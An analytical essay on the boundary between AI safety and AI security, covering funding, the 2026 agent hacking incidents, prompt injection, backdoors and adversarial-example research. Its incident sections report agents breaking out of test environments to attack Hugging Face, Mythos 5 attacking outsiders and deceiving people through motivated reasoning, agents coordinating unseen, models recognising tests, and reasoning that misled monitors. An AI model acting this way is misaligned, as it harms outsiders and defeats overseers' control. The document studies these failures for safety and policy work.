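| NSF, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| Cyberagentur, 2023 | Security | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Technical AI safety | Yes, but it preferred failures that nobody had provoked |
| DARPA, SABER, 2025 | Battlefield AI | Yes, this was its purpose |

NSF is the only funder in the table that excluded research on attackers from one programme and invited it in another. For the others, the heading mostly reflects why they wanted the research. DARPA wanted military systems that an enemy could not deceive, and Open Philanthropy wanted evidence about whether models had learned what their developers meant to teach them.

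### What the projects studied

A programme's name does not reliably describe the projects it funds. The first 11 awards from NSF's safety programme, worth $10.9 million in total, included a project with "Adversarial scenarios" in its title. The University of Virginia team planned to search for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then improve the software to prevent the same failures. The method resembles an attack, but nobody is attacking the car, so the project could qualify despite the exclusion.

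Another award went to a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking what AI programs generate. According to the announcement, the work would reduce unexpected failures, prevent bias and discrimination, and align AI systems with human values. Roytburg and Miller might well have classified a paper from the project as mixed, although the programme that funded it had "safe" in its name.

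The same problem affects any comparison of safety spending with security spending. Open Philanthropy's robustness grants would count as safety and GARD as security, yet both paid researchers to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Xie's work at Santa Cruz received another $114,000 in January 2023. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* (2023) gives the grant's purpose as research on "adversarial robustness in AI systems" and mentions neither safety nor security.

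## The 2026 agent incidents, read as alignment failures and as security failures

Case C describes a hypothetical agent that logs in to a forbidden server to finish its task. In the summer of 2026, AI companies and British government testers disclosed several similar real incidents, in which agents attacked outsiders while trying to complete a test. Safety researchers and security specialists mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about what had failed.

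In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the test was graded. Later that month, during a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran on a simulated network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive people connected with it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

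*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two reactions to the incidents. The AI safety community mostly saw an alignment crisis, which it expects to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while security practitioners mostly saw companies that had failed to take basic precautions. By October, TIME had published an article titled *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026).

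### Models that chose forbidden means

Safety researchers had long argued that a capable agent would find routes to its goal that its designers never intended. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz called the Hugging Face attack "exactly what has been predicted". He was responding to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an evaluation nonprofit, and a contractor for Redwood Research. The investigation found that the agents had coordinated for several days on a message board that nobody had approved. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents and that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from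 one another.

The British test is better evidence that the model itself matters, because several models faced similar conditions. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Some of those five may have been less able to mount an attack, but an open internet connection cannot by itself explain why one model took 17 of the 19 actions against outsiders.

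The institute then tested whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. During the incident, the model had repeatedly described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) took the summary of its work that the model would have relied on just before the attack. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation.

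With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. But when left to carry on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". This plain prohibition worked much better than evidence of harm, but the model still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

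Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks, because the maintainer was real and arguments for the wrong answer were therefore more likely to count as invalid. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, which suggests that the cause was not a lack of ability.

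### Whether the problem grows with capability

To see how common such attacks might be, the institute tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. It recorded how often each model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason found in the models' reasoning when they held back.

| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
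| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

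OpenAI's models fit the prediction that the problem will grow. The rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's 0% is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles may go further once it can overcome them.

The results for Anthropic's newer models suggest the opposite, since all three did far better than Mythos 5. But they also raised the possibility that they were taking an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. The evidence is therefore consistent with the safety side's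 forecast but does not confirm it.

### Companies that neglected precautions

Each incident can be read as a security failure because somebody could have prevented it without knowing anything about the model's motives. The institute had given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do for a capable attacker. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and it had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the agent could not succeed without going beyond its task.

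Ordinary security measures also limited the damage. The institute's general monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Outside the institute, the reviewer who refused the code was following normal practice for any careful software project.

On this view, explaining the incidents hardly requires a new theory of machine motives. The testers had told a capable system to break into something and had not adequately restricted where it could go. Khlaaf made a similar criticism of OpenAI's engineering. Nathan Hamiel, a security researcher, accepted that AI was making real advances in offensive hacking but urged colleagues to keep the Hugging Face attack in perspective (*Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, 2026). Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, expected AI to make security work faster and more urgent without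 changing its fundamentals (*Dichotomies*, 2026).

The institute's account supports much of this criticism. It admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also said that instructions against misusing the internet had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The testers had thus left out a simple precaution partly because they expected the models to behave well.

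But the security reading leaves out part of what happened. Mythos 5 sometimes went beyond its task even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so the faulty prompt was not the only cause. Better barriers would have protected the outsiders but would not have made the model less willing to attack them.

### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

Anthropic moved from one reading towards the other within two months. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave it access. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation and seemed to believe it was one.

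In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic published a longer assessment in which it also blamed misalignment. It identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it should not have relied only on Claude's own statements to judge what the model believed. The environments had not changed, but Anthropic had learned more about the models by rerunning them from points in the original records with altered evidence.

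These experiments supply something that was missing from the discussion of case C, where the forbidden login alone could not show whether the agent was misaligned or mistaken. If a model attacks because of a sincere mistake, correcting the mistake should stop it. The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth came out differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, since the two shared a name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its behaviour was reckless, but it responded to correction.
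- **An internal research model** spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. It stopped when it discovered its error. In most of the reruns, however, it kept attacking, so stopping may have been luck.
- **Claude Mythos 5** barely changed its behaviour when researchers made the evidence of a real internet clearer, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise it as real.

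The last result is the best evidence of biased reasoning from either investigation, because it compares Mythos 5 with itself. The model could read the evidence correctly but tended not to in the middle of a task.

Using one label for all three incidents would hide these differences. A clear statement of which systems it was allowed to attack might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but none of the prompts included one. Mythos 5 seems to have had a deeper fault, which a better prompt might have hidden.

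Even after changing its diagnosis, Anthropic believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI should be treated as a "normal technology", agree with security practitioners that the incidents were primarily security failures. They think OpenAI failed to protect against its own agents, and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they reject the idea that companies only need to apply "30-year-old security methods to a new domain", because keeping agents within limits as they become more capable will require new research, usable tools and organisations that adopt those tools.

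They call this work AI control. They expect additional effort to achieve more there than in alignment, because companies have neglected control techniques that already exist, but this does not imply that alignment is unimportant. The institute's missing instruction is a good example of what they mean, since including it would have taken almost no effort.

Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with the safety community about what the incidents mean for the future. They think safety researchers assume that a rogue agent will lead to an endless list of dangers, and therefore treat it as inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers and build defences against each. They consider hacking urgent because agents can do it autonomously, and they want similar investment against biological and military risks. They take some comfort that the agents' behaviour became public while the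 agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm.

They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise during testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

### The safety side's reply

One reply is that control partly depends on alignment. Many monitors work by reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on records of its incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. A model can unintentionally disable a safeguard through self-deception or something that resembles it.

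Other safeguards did better when tested on the known incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly cite these results as evidence that control works, but the safeguards might do worse against new kinds of incident. Published defences against prompt attacks had also looked strong until researchers attacked them in new ways.

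A second reply is that barriers sometimes fail. Anthropic called secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers" and argued that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail. This matters more outside a laboratory, because a customer who wants an agent to book travel or repair software usually has to let it reach outside systems, while a tester can disconnect it from the internet. Strict permissions can help, but in the experiments on prompt injection they also stopped agents from finishing many of their tasks.

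Safety researchers can also dispute dealing with one danger at a time, because the same fault may appear in several areas. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then found reasons to join in. This resembles the biased reasoning in the hacking incidents, although it involved no hacking. However, Anthropic thinks the severe behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Järviniemi and colleagues have no evidence about settings other than hacking exercises.

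How much weight these replies deserve depends mostly on whether control will keep pace with more capable agents. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that it can if companies invest in it. Many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make monitoring less effective just as it became more necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case on the 2026 incidents themselves, since isolation and existing filters would have prevented most or all of the harm. The incidents provide much less evidence about agents that can recognise a monitor and work around it.

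### What the institute and the companies concluded

UK AISI pursued both explanations. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of this work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

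Three weeks later, UK AISI, which had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The post defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. This is broader than Christiano's definition, which concerns what a system is trying to do. The post also states that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", a principle security specialists would endorse.

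Anthropic's comments on the British incident shifted in the same way as its comments on its own incident. In August it said a broader conversation was needed about how to test capable agents safely, Axios reported. In October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the security trade press began to describe the incident in terms of the model's conduct. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, described "severe overreach and dishonesty" by the model.

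OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "an important moment for AI safety" in a statement to Fortune (2026). In its later technical report, the company promised to improve alignment and training as well as supervision, infrastructure and incident response. Mowshowitz welcomed these steps but was disappointed that OpenAI had examined neither its safety culture nor its general approach to alignment. His complaint about culture is close to what security practitioners were saying, although he is firmly on the safety side.

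### Disagreements about words and about responsibility

Some of the dispute disappears once people ask separately why the model tried to attack an outsider and why it was able to. In a single incident, misalignment can explain the attempt and poor security can explain why it was possible.

The term "control" adds to the confusion. Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as security for AI agents and recommend it as an alternative to further investment in alignment. But safety researchers, especially at Redwood Research, developed much of the existing control work, and funders have paid for it as AI safety. A security specialist could therefore support a control project because it restricts an untrusted program, while a safety researcher could support the same project because it limits the damage from a misaligned model.

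The choice of diagnosis matters more when one organisation trains the model and another runs the test, because it affects which of them is held responsible. OpenAI did both in the Hugging Face case, so it bears responsibility on either reading. In the British case, calling the incident an alignment failure puts responsibility on Anthropic, which trained Mythos 5, while calling it a security failure puts it on the institute, which left the internet open. Anthropic's own incidents all took place in environments built by one outside partner. In July, Anthropic put more of the blame on those environments, but in September it put more on its own training.

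Khlaaf had warned that attributing intent to models lets a company avoid responsibility. But the company can still be held responsible, because it trained the model. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that the companies create problems and then write letters asking others to solve them. *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (Martin, 2026) challenges them to propose a realistic legal framework for holding someone accountable for agents' actions. Under a strict version of such a framework, the victim of an attack would not have to prove whether the model was misaligned or the test environment was badly built.

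ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them.

Booth also describes a dispute over "who gets to decide whether it's safe". In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed senators on the dangers of AI. The security specialist Rob T. Lee objected in *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026) that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response was in the room. Cotra had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, and both Anthropic and the British institute have since asked METR for independent reviews of their own incidents.

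## Whether the boundaries left problems neglected

Rob T. Lee objected that senators heard about AI risk with no cybersecurity specialist in the room. His objection is one version of a wider claim that how people sort problems into fields decides which problems get attention. Anyone can make that claim about any unsolved problem, so it needs a test.

### What would count as neglect

A boundary caused neglect if four things are true:

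- People recognised the problem at the time.
- It fell outside the remit of those who could have worked on it.
- It got little effort for its importance.
- It would have got more effort under another label.

The American rules on medical devices come close to meeting all four. They covered safety risks but left manufacturers paying too little attention to hackers.

Whether a problem meets the third condition depends on whose work is counted. The 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes adversarial robustness as a crowded subject, but notes in a footnote that people focused on existential risk had given it comparatively little attention. A problem is not neglected overall if one community ignores it but another writes thousands of papers about it, though parts of it may be neglected. The footnote's example of a neglected part is attacks that can change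 an input without limit.

The available staff figures are too coarse to show which problems were neglected. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts adversarial robustness and jailbreaks in a miscellaneous category, together with scalable oversight and anything else that is hard to classify.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened under different boundaries. The best evidence would be a problem that attracted much more work after its label changed, when little else had changed.

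### Prompt injection in deployed assistants, 2022–2025

Prompt injection easily meets the first condition. It had a name by September 2022, and OWASP has ranked it first on its list of risks in every edition since 2023.

Researchers were slower to study prompt injection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 78 papers up to 20 October 2025 in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, about two for each month since the problem was named. They left out papers on jailbreaking and searched by hand, so they probably missed some. Research on attacks in general was growing much faster. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) found that yearly publications on automated red teaming, which uses software to search for a system's weaknesses, roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, reaching 1,352. The two searches differ too much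 for an exact comparison, but prompt injection was clearly a small part of research on attacks.

Whether 78 papers was too few depends on how much harm people could foresee. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski) reports that people worried about assistants leaking emails and company documents, though some expected this to affect only a few. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes vendor-confirmed attacks on real products. One could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything, and another could run an attacker's code through GitHub Copilot. Planted instructions were still rare on the open web. A scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found just over 12,000, or about one per 100,000 addresses. But malicious ones are spreading, and Google found 32% more in February 2026 than three months earlier.

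The case is weaker on the second condition, because both fields were open to work on prompt injection. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed how simple handwritten inputs could hijack GPT-3 or reveal its hidden instructions. It was published in November 2022, two months after Willison named the problem, and won the best-paper award at a workshop on machine-learning safety. It described the hijacked model as "misaligned". Security researchers had treated it as their problem from the start. Some programmes excluded prompt injection or ranked it low, including OpenAI's first bug bounty and, later, Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, but researchers could study it elsewhere.

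There is better evidence that the boundary affected which solutions people tried. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) complained of "alarmingly little progress" in the two and a half years to April 2025. Most of the proposals he had seen added more AI, such as a second model trained to spot attacks. CaMeL, which splits an agent's work between two models, was the first mitigation he found credible, and he noted that it relied on established ideas from security engineering.

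Willison had proposed a simpler version of CaMeL in April 2023. It did not track where data came from, so an attacker who tampered with a user's meeting notes could still make the assistant send a document to the wrong address. Security specialists already had tools for this, yet two years passed before CaMeL combined them with Willison's design. Edoardo Debenedetti, who led the work on CaMeL, had also co-written the paper in which Qi and colleagues urged people managing AI risks to use both safety and security perspectives.

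Two years is not long, however, and there are other explanations for the delay. Few assistants could take consequential actions in 2022, so there was less to protect. CaMeL also needs a model that can program well enough to turn a user's request into working code. Companies had commercial reasons to release assistants before securing them. The analyst firm RedMonk published an interview with Willison about "industry's tardy response".

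Even a good design like CaMeL does not protect users who connect tools to an assistant themselves, as Willison pointed out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Those users can stay safe only by never combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. More research under another heading would not have changed which tools those users connected.

Judged by the amount of research on it, prompt injection was therefore not neglected. It is still plausible that closer contact with security engineers would have produced designs like CaMeL sooner.

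### Behaviours planted through training data

Of the problems that might have been neglected, backdoors, which attackers can plant by corrupting a model's training data, are the easiest to rule out, because every field has claimed them. Machine-learning papers had described poisoned data by 2011 and backdoors by 2019. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues put backdoors under safety, and many papers at that year's ICLR workshop on security and safety dealt with backdoors or corrupted data. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed backdoors among its favourite topics, and the American government told CAISI to look for them in adversaries' models.

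Research on language models does look sparse in some areas. In Wang and colleagues' collection of papers on prompt injection, only two of the 37 attack papers involved planting triggers in training data. But most research on data poisoning would not have appeared in a collection on that topic.

Cost and difficulty explain any shortage of research better than the fields' labels do. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of attack and defence research on language models, using a list of seven difficulties. Only research on poisoning and backdoors faced all seven. A proper experiment requires training one model on poisoned data and another on clean data, and a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Developers also train such models in several stages, and a later stage may overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. They explicitly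 train against most of the behaviour an attacker would want to plant, such as harmful answers, whereas developers of image classifiers don't train them to avoid a label such as "cat".

A university team lacks access to the models and computers of a large AI company, and its project would cost the same whether the team called it safety or security.

### The security of model weights before 2024

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that some models would be too dangerous to let thieves copy. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. RAND did not publish its list of 38 ways to steal weights, the fullest public study of the problem, until 2024.

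The shortage of earlier public studies is weak evidence of neglect. Corporate security teams routinely protect valuable files from theft, and a company that does this well has little reason to publish the details. Developers also had a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying their models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the companies spent on security, so the third condition remains unproven.

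The protection of model weights also got attention without needing a new label. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. A month later, Britain included the theft of weights in its plan for an institute that still had "safety" in its name. The growing power of the models explains the timing well enough. If anything, the Australian practitioner who complained about work on weights in 2026 thought it was getting too much attention compared with the defence of AI systems themselves.

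### Bias and other social harms in government institutes

Bias meets the first two conditions. The British plan of 2023 named bias and discrimination as subjects for testing, but in 2025 the government announced that the renamed institute would not focus on bias. NIST removed "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the American institute's partners.

Researchers elsewhere did not neglect these harms. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more ethics papers than safety papers. But academics usually can't test a model until a company releases it, while a government institute may get access earlier. If effort means official tests of the strongest models, bias probably meets the third condition too.

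The fourth condition is doubtful. Britain's institute included no results on bias in its first published findings in May 2024, nine months before it changed its name, so keeping the word "safety" would probably not have led it to do much more on bias. Ministers chose the new name and the narrower remit together, so the name seems to reflect their priorities more than it caused them. In America, the change followed an election.

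A name may still make a decision to exclude bias easier to defend. An institute for AI security can say that bias is another body's responsibility, without having to explain, as an institute for AI safety would, why unfair treatment by a machine is not a harm. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the name affected the decision in either country.

Joining safety and security might not have protected this work either. Qi and colleagues want risk management to cover both, but they mention fairness and privacy only as other subjects with their own communities, and refer readers to other work on them.

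### Thousands of papers and no solution

None of the four candidate problems clearly meets every condition. Bias comes closest, but politics explains its exclusion better than classification does. Adversarial examples received the attention that the other problems supposedly lacked, which is a further reason to doubt that labels have much influence.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. His reading guide for newcomers (Carlini, 2018) linked to the list when it was still short enough that someone might read much of it.

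| Date | Papers on adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | More than 1,000 |
| July 2024 | More than 9,000 |
| September 2025 | 13,697 |

The first and last figures come from the list, which stopped updating in September 2025, according to *New pages*, Waseda University's announcement of a continuation. Carlini gave the middle figure in a talk. If all three figures are comparable, the list was growing by roughly 300 papers a month near the end. At that rate, it would have added as many papers in about eight days as Wang and colleagues found on prompt injection in three years.

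These papers did not produce a solution. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes how Carlini and three colleagues spent two months breaking 13 more defences. Four years later, in a Vienna Alignment Workshop talk recorded as *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warned alignment researchers about what could happen to their field. Carlini said that progress on a standard set of small images had looked roughly linear until 2020 and had then levelled off.

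Putting a problem in the security field does not guarantee that people will evaluate it well, even when testing is easy. Carlini tested a defence that had just appeared at a leading security conference, where it had passed review. The model was normally right about 92% of the time, but under the usual gradient-based attack, which changes an image to increase the model's error, its accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. An attack should not improve a model, so Carlini changed one character in the code to push the images in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

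The thousands of papers mostly dealt with tiny changes to images, so they don't show that attention makes no difference. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers kept publishing powerful mathematical attacks although real attackers seemed to use simple tactics. Gilmer and colleagues had said much the same in 2018. Many researchers can therefore work on a subject while the part that matters to victims gets little work, even without a boundary between fields.

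### Harder problems and repetitive papers

Rando, Carlini and their colleagues argue that research on attacks has become harder since it moved from image classifiers to language models. Their paper began circulating in February 2025, and by the time it appeared at a conference in 2026, its full title included the claim that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

One reason they give is that problems are harder to define. A researcher can say exactly when a model has mistaken a photograph of a cat for guacamole, but not when an answer is "harmful". Another is that limits on the attacker have disappeared. Requiring changes to the cat photograph to be tiny makes sense, because turning it into a picture of a dog would not be an interesting attack. Jailbreaks have no sensible equivalent of that rule, because a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the request is worded.

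Problems are also harder to solve, partly because a computer cannot improve a text attack in tiny steps, as it can an image attack. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found better attacks than automated methods did, so defenders lacked a reliable way to generate strong attacks to train against. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human competitors in at least one set of scenarios, so this obstacle may be temporary.

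Third, results are harder to check. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. A defence can also look safe by refusing everything. And companies update their models without saying so, which can make it impossible to repeat an experiment.

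Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, so slower progress is to be expected. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept this for typical attacks but think that protection against the worst ones has barely improved. The low attack success rates that companies reported in 2026 make that judgement look somewhat harsh, although determined attackers still succeeded in the harder tests.

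Their argument offers an explanation for neglect that doesn't blame labels. A problem that is hard to define, solve and evaluate can remain open for years even when many people in the right field work on it. But boundaries can add to the difficulty, because a problem that needs knowledge from two fields is harder for anyone trained in only one.

Javier Rando had made a separate complaint about how researchers choose projects. His ICLR blog post *Do not write jailbreak papers* compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for slightly better scores. A typical paper takes a model everyone knows is vulnerable and shows that a variation on an existing trick works 5% more often. Rando thought these variations taught researchers little, and pointed out that people testing a model's robustness still used the original gradient-based attack, GCG,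 instead of its slightly improved successors. He argued that researchers should attack systems that their makers claim are robust, or study new kinds of product.

Colleagues replied that minor papers still train people and build up knowledge, and that authors are poor judges of how important their own work is. Rando largely agreed with the first point but wanted newcomers to work where an extra person would make more difference.

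This complaint weakens the claim that labels caused the shortage of work on prompt injection. Researchers who added to the many papers on fictional role-play jailbreaks could have studied hijacked email assistants instead, using much the same skills and often presenting at the same conferences. But jailbreaks were easier to score. Testing them requires only a list of forbidden questions and a model to ask, whereas a realistic test of prompt injection requires an agent with working tools and something worth stealing.

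### Whether to keep the fields apart

Safety and security need different expertise, which is a good reason to keep them as separate fields. Qi and colleagues observe that safety work deals directly with damage to people, so it often requires knowledge of how society uses a system. Security work requires practice in thinking like an attacker and may pay less attention to the kind of damage an attack causes. Few people are good at both, and a merged field could easily end up with reviewers expert in neither.

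Separate fields can also make responsibility clearer and keep work focused. If an email assistant leaks files, its users need to know which team will fix it, not just that the problem falls under AI risk. Preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects, as Yudkowsky argued, and a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between them whatever they are called.

Carlini warned alignment researchers that if their problem includes the whole problem of adversarial examples, "you're going to lose". Carlini advised them to look for a version of alignment that they can solve without solving robustness first, but also to borrow the attacker's point of view, since a failure that a determined adversary cannot produce is unlikely to happen by chance. Following this advice requires some contact between the fields but not a merger.

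One argument for merging the fields is that some problems require knowledge of both safety and security, and the National Science Foundation's separate programmes for safety and cybersecurity made these problems hard to assign to either one. Separate fields also duplicate work and develop different terms. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of attack categories. However, most of that confusion over terms arose among people who already worked on the same problem, so a merger might not have prevented it.

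One possible compromise comes from nuclear power, where safety and security have had separate treaties and policies for decades. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the two communities would benefit from more collaboration and shared knowledge, but it did not ask them to merge. Some AI research takes the same approach. FAR.AI, a safety group, based its preferred alignment strategy on the security principle of giving each program as few privileges as possible, and CaMeL applied methods from security engineering to a problem that many people had tried to solve with training.

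The evidence favours this arrangement over a merger, provided that somebody is responsible for problems that cross the boundary. OpenAI's safety and security teams already jointly sort reports of flaws and transfer them between teams when necessary. Funders could do the same with proposals. They could also ask applicants, as Rando and colleagues suggest, whether they are studying a real security weakness or trying to understand something scientifically. Either can be worth funding, but a toy problem that helps scientific understanding may be useless as a test of security.

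Reassigning responsibility for a problem is not enough if the newly responsible organisation does different work. In Britain, for example, a competition to find ways to reduce discrimination does not replace testing the leading models for bias.
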